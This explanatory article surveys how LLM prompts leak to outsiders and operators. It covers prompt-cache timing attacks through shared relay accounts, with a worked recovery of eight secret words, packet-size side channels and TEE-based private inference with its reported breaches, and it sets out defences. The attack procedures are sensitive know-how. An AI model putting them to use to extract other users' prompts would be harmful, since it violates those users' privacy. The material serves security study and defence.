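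The researchers tested 24 of 28 labels for closed chat models that were among the most used on OpenRouter in the week to 1 August 2026. Twelve let one account read another's cache entries on at least one route, one didn't on the route tested, and 11 gave inconclusive results. The 12 positive labels carried 33.7% of the volume of the eligible models, or 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These percentages don't measure the share of requests at risk, because a label can have several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

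A hit could also mean that the provider shares one cache among all its customers, as some did in 2024. To check, the researchers repeated the test on one route with each customer supplying a separate provider key. The second customer read the first's cache entries in all five trials with OpenRouter's own credentials but never with separate keys, so the shared credential was responsible for the hits.

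Large relays can't easily fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but limits each organisation to 100 workspaces. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates extra organisations only on request.

The clinic's software firm has the same problem on a smaller scale, since all its patients reach the provider through one account. The firm's server puts the system prompt in front of every question, so a visitor could type a guess at another patient's question and time the reply without knowing that prompt. The time saved by a few matching words would probably be too small to notice. A long medical letter that a patient had pasted in would be easier to detect, at least for someone who already had a copy of it.

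### From a hit to eight words

Sun and colleagues also tried to recover text that the attacker didn't have. Through a commercial relay, a victim account they controlled sent a Grok model from xAI about 960 known words followed by eight secret words. The attacker knew the four candidates for each secret word, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits. At each position, the attacker tried all four and looked for the one that raised the reported count of cached tokens by one. This recovered all eight words.

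The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache. To allow for this, the attacker used a second text that the victim had never sent, with the same structure and length but a different opening. It tried every guess on both texts and subtracted one count from the other. For the first word, the three wrong guesses scored −15 and the right one scored −14. When the researchers replayed the attack without the victim's request, all four guesses scored −15, so the difference came from the victim's text. The attack took 128 requests, and the whole experiment took 258.

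This method works only if the provider reports cached tokens one at a time, the victim's text stays in the cache, and every guess reaches the machine that holds it. Of 11 Grok labels on one relay, only one consistently reported single tokens, and two counted in blocks of 128. In two attempts with eight candidates per position, a wrong guess missed the cache, so the attacker couldn't compare the scores and stopped.

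The list of candidate words must also include the right one, and the number of requests grows quickly as the list gets longer. The researchers calculate that recovering eight positions, with 2,048 possible words at each, would take 98,370 requests. They found no stable way to extract arbitrary text from a commercial service, so the result mainly shows that recovery is possible under favourable conditions.

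### Keeping customers apart

A relay can give each customer a separate domain that the provider enforces, if it can get enough domains. Otherwise, it can compute an identifier from the customer's login and a secret key, and attach it to every cache lookup and write. Customers can't forge the identifier, but a retry, a fallback or a second relay can remove the protection by dropping or overwriting it.

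The researchers added such an identifier to NewAPI and tested it against OpenAI's real service. Before the change, one customer read the other's cache entries in all three trials. Afterwards this never happened, and customers still got cache hits on their own repeated text. However, the identifier went in a field that OpenAI provides to help with routing, and OpenAI doesn't promise that the field controls access.

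Separating customers completely is expensive, because programs such as coding agents send the same long public instructions for everyone. In a replay of 5,713 requests, complete separation raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original. Adding the customer identifier only after the public instructions raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5% and exposed no private tokens. The split has to line up with the blocks in which the provider counts cached tokens, or a block could contain both public and private text. *CachePrune* (2026) also shares only part of each prompt, but it has to identify which tokens are sensitive. A filter for names and numbers could easily overlook a question about missed doses.

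A provider might prefer to keep one shared cache and hide cache hits. Gu and colleagues suggested delaying fast replies so that they looked like misses. Sun and Xiao show that this doesn't work on its own, because a hit frees the processor earlier for every request waiting behind it. An attacker can send a guess followed by a burst of requests for one-token answers, then time the replies to the burst. On an idle server, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner, regardless of when the reply to the guess arrived.

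In a test that replayed recorded traffic on one server at up to half its capacity, a single guess was enough to detect a cached text of at least 256 tokens almost every time, with very few false alarms. The attack works only if no other request arrives for a fraction of a second, and it works less well when a service has many machines. Random delays would hide cache hits only if they averaged at least nine times the time saved, which would defeat the purpose of caching.

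Sun and Xiao also prove, more generally, that if customers can't detect each other's text at all, no customer can benefit from another's text being in the cache, and only the provider gains. They recommend separating caches wherever users shouldn't learn about each other. Since the provider can't tell the clinic's patients apart, the clinic's software would have to send a different salt (a value mixed into the cache labels) for each patient.

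### Packet sizes and timing

Someone watching the network doesn't need an account with the provider. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, work out the length of every token in a streamed answer from the sizes of the encrypted packets. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each update, so the observer subtracts the previous length from the new one.

The sentence "I have an itchy rash" gives lengths of 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit any such sequence. Even "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun, can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained two language models to turn lengths into text. One reconstructs the first sentence, since assistants tend to open in similar ways, and the other uses the sentences already recovered to reconstruct the rest. Both were also trained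 on sample answers from the assistant under attack to learn its style.

The method reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%. It recovers answers rather than prompts, but an answer often makes the question obvious and sometimes repeats it. At least 11 of the 16 services the researchers examined were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts models, responded by adding a random amount of extra text to each message, but most of the industry didn't. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested 28 models from major providers on a simpler task. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the size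 and timing of the encrypted packets.

For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without false alarms. The classifiers relied mostly on packet size. Packet timing alone also gave some information, and McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier attacks that used it. Some services speed up generation by guessing easy tokens in advance, so an observer can learn something about the text by seeing which parts arrive quickly.

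McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that a classifier tuned to find 20% of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. This is much less certain than it sounds, because their published figures imply a test with only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among these would mean a false alarm rate of more than four in 10,000, and fewer than one in 20 flagged conversations would then be about money laundering. They advise interpreting these projections conservatively.

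After McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft also began padding responses with random text. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. This drop probably matters more than its size suggests. In the main experiment, a model on which the classifier scored 93.4% was hard to monitor at scale, because about 98% of flagged conversations were false alarms when the classifier was tuned to find one in ten of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not a practical one with current methods, though padding does not hide timing.

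Sending several tokens in each packet also reduces the risk, and groups of five removed most of it for most of the models tested. This defense isn't reliable, though, because the classifier still scored 99.1% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which already sent more than four tokens at a time.

Padding protects only the part of the route where someone adds it. If the clinic's server removes the provider's padding and then streams the answer to the patient's browser one token at a time, the owner of the hotspot sees unpadded packets. To prevent this, the software firm would have to add its own padding or send the answer in larger pieces.

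### Shared processors

Customers who rent computing time may run their own programs on the same hardware as someone else's model. This gives them signals that an ordinary user of a chatbot or API doesn't get.

MoEcho, an attack that Ruyi Ding and colleagues published in 2025, targets mixture-of-experts models. According to Nuriyev and Kulp, it reads Nvidia's performance counters, which record how hard parts of a graphics processor are working, and infers which experts the model is using. A simple classifier then turns the sequence of experts into text. Fu and colleagues write that MoEcho reconstructs generated text this way, infers attributes of a prompt from the load on each expert, and works on ordinary processors too.

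Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder recovered most tokens from complete expert records, which suggests that an attacker could get more text out of such measurements than MoEcho's simple classifier does. But they gave their decoder the experts directly, while an attacker would have to infer them from noisy counters. Neither result shows how much text someone could recover from a busy commercial server, where the model handles many requests together.

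Dividing a processor between customers doesn't remove every signal that one customer could use to learn about another's work. Fu and colleagues used power readings to infer someone's age despite such a division. They cite another attack, Behind Bars, which estimated prompt lengths and distinguished between prompts of the same length sent to mixture-of-experts models. Operators can hide performance counters from customers and avoid putting strangers on the same processor when the work is sensitive.

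### How these views compare with the operator's

The co-tenant in the KeyPooling experiment needed 128 requests to identify the eight secret words, and also needed a list of four candidates for each word. The operator could have read the words from the request that contained them, without sending any requests itself.

Outsiders also tend to learn either what was sent or who sent it, but not both. A cache hit shows that someone in the same domain sent a text, but not which account it came from. The owner of the hotspot may know which laptop connected to the clinic's website, but can only estimate what the conversation was about. The software firm has both the content and the person's identity, and the inference provider has the exact words even when a relay hides who sent them.

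Outsiders also have less time than operators. A co-tenant has to test the right guess before the cache entry expires, and a network observer has to be recording traffic when the answer arrives. An operator that keeps logs can search them months later, even for a prompt it had no reason to look for when it was sent.

Operators can greatly reduce what these outsiders learn by separating caches, padding packets and hiding hardware readings, but these steps don't affect the operator's own access. A patient can't easily tell whether the provider has taken them. The software firm can check part of this by opening two accounts with its relay and running the four-request test, but a good result applies only to the route and time tested.

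## Serving a model without letting the operator read the prompt

Some providers now offer private inference, which is meant to stop even the provider from reading the patient's question about warfarin. Nearly all of them use a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner.

### From attestation to answer

Some server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so a hypervisor that copies this memory gets scrambled data. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models also need graphics processors, so Nvidia added a confidential mode to its H100 and later chips. This mode encrypts the data passing between the graphics processor and the protected virtual machine.

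*OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for private inference on this hardware, describes each step. If the clinic's software firm used it, the patient's question would travel like this:

1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware records hashes, or fingerprints, of the software it loads. Any change to that software gives a different fingerprint.
2. The machine creates a private key, which stays in its encrypted memory, and a matching public key.
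3. The processor and the graphics processor sign a report that covers the fingerprints and the public key. A verification service checks the signatures and issues a certificate, the attestation.
4. The firm's software checks the certificate's signature, compares the fingerprints with published ones, and confirms that the certificate covers the public key it received. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
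5. The firm's software creates its own pair of keys, works out a session key, encrypts the question with it and sends it.
6. The protected machine works out the same session key, decrypts the question and runs the model. It encrypts the answer, then erases the prompt and the KV cache before the answer leaves.

The machine and the firm can agree on a session key without sending it. Suppose the numbers 5 and 23 are public. The machine picks 6 as its private key and publishes the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The firm picks 15 and publishes the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The machine then computes 19⁶ and the firm computes 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2, which is the session key. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19 pass between them. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could find the private keys by trial, but OpenPcc uses a related method with numbers far too large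 for that.

The certificate must cover the public key because an operator could otherwise hand out its own key, read the question, and encrypt it again for the real machine. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a similar sequence using AMD's protection. Each message includes a one-time number so that nobody can record the message and send it again.

### Who is shut out, and what the operator still sees

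OpenPcc assumes an attacker with privileged access to the provider's whole infrastructure, such as a dishonest cloud company or one of the provider's own administrators. This attacker may control the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the monitoring software and the gateway, and still get only encrypted text. A relay can't read the request either, as long as the customer encrypts it for the protected machine. The hidden states, logits and expert selections also stay inside that machine, so the operator has nothing to reconstruct the prompt from. A service that moves its KV cache out unencrypted loses much of this protection.

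The hardware doesn't hide the length or timing of messages, so the operator can try the same packet-length attacks as anyone on the network. The gateway also has to read some details that travel outside the encryption, such as the model's name and the account to bill. The protection works only against the inference provider. The clinic's software firm can still read the patient's question, because its server does the checking and encrypting. To keep the question from the firm, the patient's browser would have to do both.

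The customer also has to trust the software inside the machine and the company that made the chip. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that TEEs only shift trust from the cloud provider to a chip maker such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. It points out that researchers are still finding flaws in processors eight years after Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let one program read another's data.

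An operator who can't decrypt the model's answers gains much less from making it copy the prompt into them. The operator could still train the model to vary the length of its answers according to the prompt, which would leak a little information with each request.

### What the companies offer

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for Apple's devices, is the most widely used system of this kind. Apple publishes its server software images in a public log. Outsiders can inspect these images but can't rebuild them from source. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay to hide users' network addresses from its servers. But Apple makes the chips and issues the certificates, so users still have to trust Apple, even though the system is supposed to prevent it from reading their prompts.

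Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's protection with Google's own AI chips. Google Cloud also has a software kit for customers who run their own models on its machines. The kit checks the attestation, then encrypts prompts so that only the protected server can read them.

OpenPcc compares the designs of Apple, Google and Anthropic on seven properties, using only public evidence.

| Property | Apple | Google | Anthropic |
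|---|---|---|---|
| Only the protected machine can decrypt the prompt | yes | yes | partly |
| The system erases the data after each request | yes | yes | partly |
| Outsiders can rebuild the software and check it | partly | no | no |
| The system hides who sent the request | yes | yes | no |
| The user can check the machine remotely | yes | yes | no |
| Someone other than the operator vouches for the hardware | no | yes | yes |
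| Anyone can buy the hardware | no | partly | partly |

Two of these grades contradict the paper's text, which argues that Google, like Apple, vouches for its own hardware and that all three designs provide attestation. The paper also gives OpenPcc full marks on every property.

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, not a service. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out design principles and security risks. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a way to protect the company's model weights as well as its users' data. A company that runs a closed model on rented machines needs to keep the weights secret from the machines' owner. Attestation also helps with this, because the company can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until the machine has passed its checks.

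OpenAI began a trial of Private Inference on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the trial is open to a small group of business customers and that OpenAI lists the product as alpha. He also reports that the company is adding computing capacity but has given no date for general release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI hasn't published a price. The company says that prompts and answers stay encrypted within hardware that customers can verify, and that its own staff can't read them. The trial is too new for outsiders to have tested these claims.

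A provider that can't read prompts also has trouble spotting abuse. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that a provider need not choose between safety and privacy. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated software to look for patterns across a customer's related requests. Those requests stay on systems the customer controls, or on OpenAI's systems in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. OpenAI receives the category and severity of a suspected problem but no text, so it still learns something about what a flagged customer was doing. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review.

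Anthropic's comparable system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts directly to the customer. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, says Anthropic has opened a test version to business customers. The design limits what Anthropic stores, but doesn't stop its servers from reading a prompt while the model processes it.

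Since 16 September 2026, Cohere's commercial Model Vault service, which gives each customer a separate copy of the model, has run on Intel or AMD protected machines with Nvidia graphics processors in confidential mode. Cohere registers the approved fingerprints with an Intel service, which checks them when a machine starts, and it plans to publish the serving software for outside auditors. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system repeats the check for each request or runs it only at startup. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup. A startup check shows which software the machine loaded, but an attacker may take over that software later.

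Meta uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to summarise WhatsApp messages, which ordinarily only the people in a conversation can read. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a temporary key that the phone shares with the protected server and that Meta can't access. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before the launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised the feature's privacy, all of which Meta has fixed.

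One lesson the firm draws is about unmeasured inputs, which are files or settings that the protected machine uses but the fingerprint doesn't cover. If the machine read such a file at startup, the operator could alter the software's behavior by changing the file, and the fingerprint would still match the published one.

### What the protection costs

Nvidia measured how much confidential mode slows its Blackwell Ultra chips, using a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Tokens per second fell by 2.0 to 7.5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% for prompts of 8,192 tokens, depending on how many requests ran at once. In the worst case, a provider would need about 8% more processors to serve the same traffic.

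These figures come from Nvidia, which had helped to tune the software for this mode. Nvidia lists the time to first token among its measurements but leaves it out of its results table. The slowdown might well be larger on that measure, because the whole prompt has to reach the graphics processor in encrypted form before the model can answer.

OpenPcc adds work beyond what the hardware protection requires, such as exchanging keys and checking certificates. In tests with Llama 3 8B on an H100, this took less than a tenth of the time the graphics processor spent running the model. Checking the certificate takes longest, but one check can cover many requests, which reduces the time to a few milliseconds per request. Cohere charges nothing extra for its protected version. Processing time and price therefore no longer explain why ordinary services leave prompts readable, although providers still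 have to buy suitable machines and rewrite some software.

### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Three smaller companies that sell private inference had serious security problems in 2026, and none of them came from broken encryption.

Phala's *Private Inference* page calls the privacy of its service "a property of the build, not a promise". Phala later reported that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model. According to ENTER.CO, the attack happened on 21 and 22 October and may have lasted until 8 November, and the attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the hardware didn't protect. Miller, who reviews such systems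 as a volunteer, thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

Before the October attack, Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in a bypass mode. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of ratings based on checks in May 2026, had also found that every one of Phala's own models ran on a development version of the software that let the operator log in. It isn't clear that the October attacker used this login. But the login settings were in a startup script covered by the fingerprint, so a customer's fingerprint check would have passed. An attestation identifies the code, but somebody still has to read the code to find out whether it lets the operator in.

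Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier incident in which a flaw, patched on 1 June, let an attacker change some customers' protected machines and add a script that ran at startup. The script may have read the secrets that the machines decrypted for their own use.

Reports disagree about which three providers OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study. Miller lists Phala, Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud, while ENTER.CO lists Phala, Together AI and Novita. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed either list. Miller's traffic figures are consistent with Phala's removal, since OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November.

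Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran their own code on one of NEAR AI's protected servers, where prompts are necessarily plain text even with the protection switched on. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests being processed, including those that customers had sent in confidential mode. The attacker also took account details for about 100 users, and the chat histories and settings of 18 agents that ran outside the protected hardware. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored private chats, and said it had patched all its servers.

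NEAR AI says that "confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host" but doesn't protect against a flaw in the enclosed software. The attacker combined two weaknesses. NEAR AI had never set the password that should protect the administrative functions of SGLang, the program that served the models, and a flaw in the company's own proxy let an outside request reach those functions.

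NEAR AI publishes its configuration, and teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every version since July. In August it noted the missing password, and in September it noted that only the proxy blocked outside access to those functions. But it didn't notice that one function could run an attacker's code, or that the proxy had a flaw. Volunteers had a good chance to catch the problem in time because the code was public, but the attacker could study the same code.

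Venice resells private inference from other providers and advertises end-to-end encryption. Customers encrypt their questions for the protected machine, which encrypts each answer with a public key sent with the request. That key travels outside the encryption, in a header that Venice's server rewrites every time. A security researcher called KTibow pointed out that a Venice employee, or anyone who broke into its server, could insert a different key and read the answers, which often reveal the questions. KTibow also argued on X that Venice or Phala could use the weakness to make the model repeat a whole conversation. Miller describes this as something an insider could do and gives no example of anyone doing it.

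OpenPcc's method avoids this problem because the session key depends on both sides' keys. If someone replaced the customer's public key in transit, the protected machine would derive the wrong session key and fail to decrypt the prompt, so it would produce no answer to steal.

Four volunteer reviews of the same Venice code since March had missed the flaw, and Miller admits one was his. He knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies depend on, a 2025 review of a shared component, and of no reward programme for people who find flaws in it. The three companies are also small, together carrying at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so their record doesn't show how well Apple's or OpenAI's larger security teams would do. It does suggest that customers should ask who has audited the enclosed software, as well as which chip it runs on.

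### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers published WireTap, an attack on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. On servers, SGX encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result every time. The researchers used these repetitions to work out the secret key the processor used to sign its attestations.

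Someone with that key can forge certificates for a machine that has no protection. Phala acknowledged that "trust collapses" at that point, but said its own service was unaffected. It announced that it would move from SGX to Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode. Later the same month, a related attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from machines with TDX, so the move gave less protection than Phala had hoped.

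Intel and AMD don't promise that their TEEs will protect against someone who can attach equipment to the server. That limit is reasonable if the customer fears hackers or curious administrators working remotely, but serious if the customer fears the operator, because the operator or its cloud company has physical access to the server. Renting machines from a large cloud company that would gain little from attacking its own hardware partly solves this, though it brings back some of the trust in reputation that TEEs were meant to replace.

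Customers may also be slow to find out that a chip is unsafe. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, notes that vulnerable machines kept passing attestation as trusted for months after researchers published flaws in SGX in 2022.

### Objections from privacy groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to using TEEs for private messages. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that end-to-end encryption mathematically guarantees that the company carrying a message can't read it. When an AI feature sends messages to a company's server, they argue, that guarantee depends on the company's hardware and software. They are less worried about features that run entirely on a phone. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, written about an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes a blunter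 case against Meta's system. It calls the foundations of confidential computing "shaky", especially against an opponent as powerful as Meta, and argues that anyone who wants AI in their chats should run it on their own device.

Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* says the goal is to preserve the level of privacy that end-to-end encryption and on-device processing provide. The Trail of Bits findings and the physical attacks make it doubtful that any TEE fully reaches that level, but Meta did pay for an audit and fix the problems the audit found. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* defends TEEs on more practical grounds, arguing that cloud servers need unencrypted data unless they use computationally intensive cryptographic techniques, and that TEEs at least separate the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it.

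Much of this disagreement is about what TEEs replace. A WhatsApp message was previously readable only on the phones of the people in the conversation, so sending it to a server adds a risk, however good the hardware is. The patient's question to the clinic was already going to a provider's server as plain text, so even an imperfect TEE keeps it from most of the people who could have read it. EFF's argument is therefore much stronger against adding AI to encrypted messaging than against using TEEs to protect services like the clinic's.

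### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can in principle hide the prompt from the operator without relying on trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt.

In a toy version, the customer's secret key is 1,000. To encrypt a small number, the customer adds a random multiple of 1,000, so 3 might become 7,003 and 4 might become 12,004. The server multiplies the two and gets 84,064,012. The customer divides by 1,000 and keeps the remainder, 12, which is 3 × 4. Addition works too, since 7,003 + 12,004 = 19,007, which leaves a remainder of 7.

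This version is easy to break, because someone with a few encrypted zeros could find the key as their common divisor. Real schemes prevent that by adding a little random noise to each number. The noise grows with every calculation, so the server has to refresh the numbers regularly, which takes a lot of computation. A language model also uses functions such as softmax, which the server has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications.

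According to OpenPcc, THOR, a 2025 system that does this on a graphics processor, generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate a 200-token answer would take almost 17 minutes, while an ordinary service streams it in seconds. *Confidential Prompting* (2024) also considers the computational overhead too high for practical use, although it reports that the method leaves the model's answers unchanged and keeps its weights secret.

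Secure multi-party computation splits each number among several machines. A 7 might become a 3 on one machine and a 4 on another. The machines then calculate together, though none of them has the original numbers. This requires owners who won't pool their shares, and a lot of communication between the machines. SPRINT, a 2026 system that combines this method with added noise, also requires slightly retraining the model before use. Schemes with less overhead that only shuffle or blur the hidden states have mostly failed to keep the text secret.

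Even a fast version of encrypted computation would leave some information visible. OpenPcc notes that these methods protect a prompt's content but not metadata such as who sent it. The server could also detect when the request came and roughly how long the answer was. For now, a customer who wants encrypted computation has to accept a very small model or a very long wait.

*Confidential Prompting* depends on a TEE but places less trust in the model's provider. Its system, Petridish, puts the provider and several customers in one protected machine, each in a separate process, and relies on an operating system that all of them can audit to keep the processes isolated. A customer could instead rent a protected machine and run the whole model there alone, but this would waste computing power, and the provider would have to hand over its weights.

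### Removing sensitive words before sending

A customer can also take sensitive details out of a prompt before sending it and put them back into the answer, which needs no cooperation from the operator. OpenAI has released a tool called Privacy Filter that finds such details. In OpenAI's example, the tool removes the recipient's name and the launch date from a business email about a product launch, but the subject line still shows that the email concerns planning for the second quarter.

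Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, try to hide clues as well as names. Their software runs on the customer's computer and divides the prompt into short pieces, or spans. Each span *i* gets a privacy score

P_i = max(D_i, C_i)

D_i is high if the span looks like a known kind of secret, such as an email address or a password. C_i measures how much a small local classifier's score for a trait of the writer falls when the span is hidden. If hiding "warfarin" lowers the score for a heart condition from 0.9 to 0.3, C_i is 0.6.

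Hiding a span can also ruin the question, so the software estimates how strongly each pair of spans depends on each other, giving the pair a weight I_ij between 0 and 1. It then looks for the set of spans S that gives the highest value of

F(S) = Σ P_i − λ Σ I_ij

The first sum covers the hidden spans, and the second covers every pair that hiding them would break up. The number λ sets the weight the software gives to keeping the question intact. Suppose "warfarin" has a privacy score of 0.6 and its links to the rest of the question add up to 1.0. With λ at 0.2, the researchers' main setting, hiding the word raises the total by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the software replaces it with a placeholder. With λ at 1, hiding it lowers the total by 0.4, so the word stays.

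In tests of PromptGraph with three small open models, simulated attackers on the server recovered the exact hidden details about 5% of the time. They correctly guessed a sensitive attribute about 35% of the time, compared with 70% when the software only masked details with recognisable formats. Preparing a long prompt of 256 spans took about 1.1 seconds. The simulated attackers had no other records about the user, so a provider that has the user's earlier requests might do better.

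Processing the questions with PromptGraph made the models' answers much worse, at least for medicine. The models answered 24.8 to 33.6% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. With four or five choices per question, guessing would score 20 to 25%. Gu and colleagues found that most other redaction methods did slightly worse, but they don't compare these results with the models' scores on the original questions. The models remained more useful for programming requests, where the sensitive parts, such as a database password, often don't affect the answer.

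That difference probably holds for redaction in general, because redaction works best when the answer doesn't depend on the secret. The clinic could remove a patient's name and phone number this way before sending the question to a provider, with or without a TEE.
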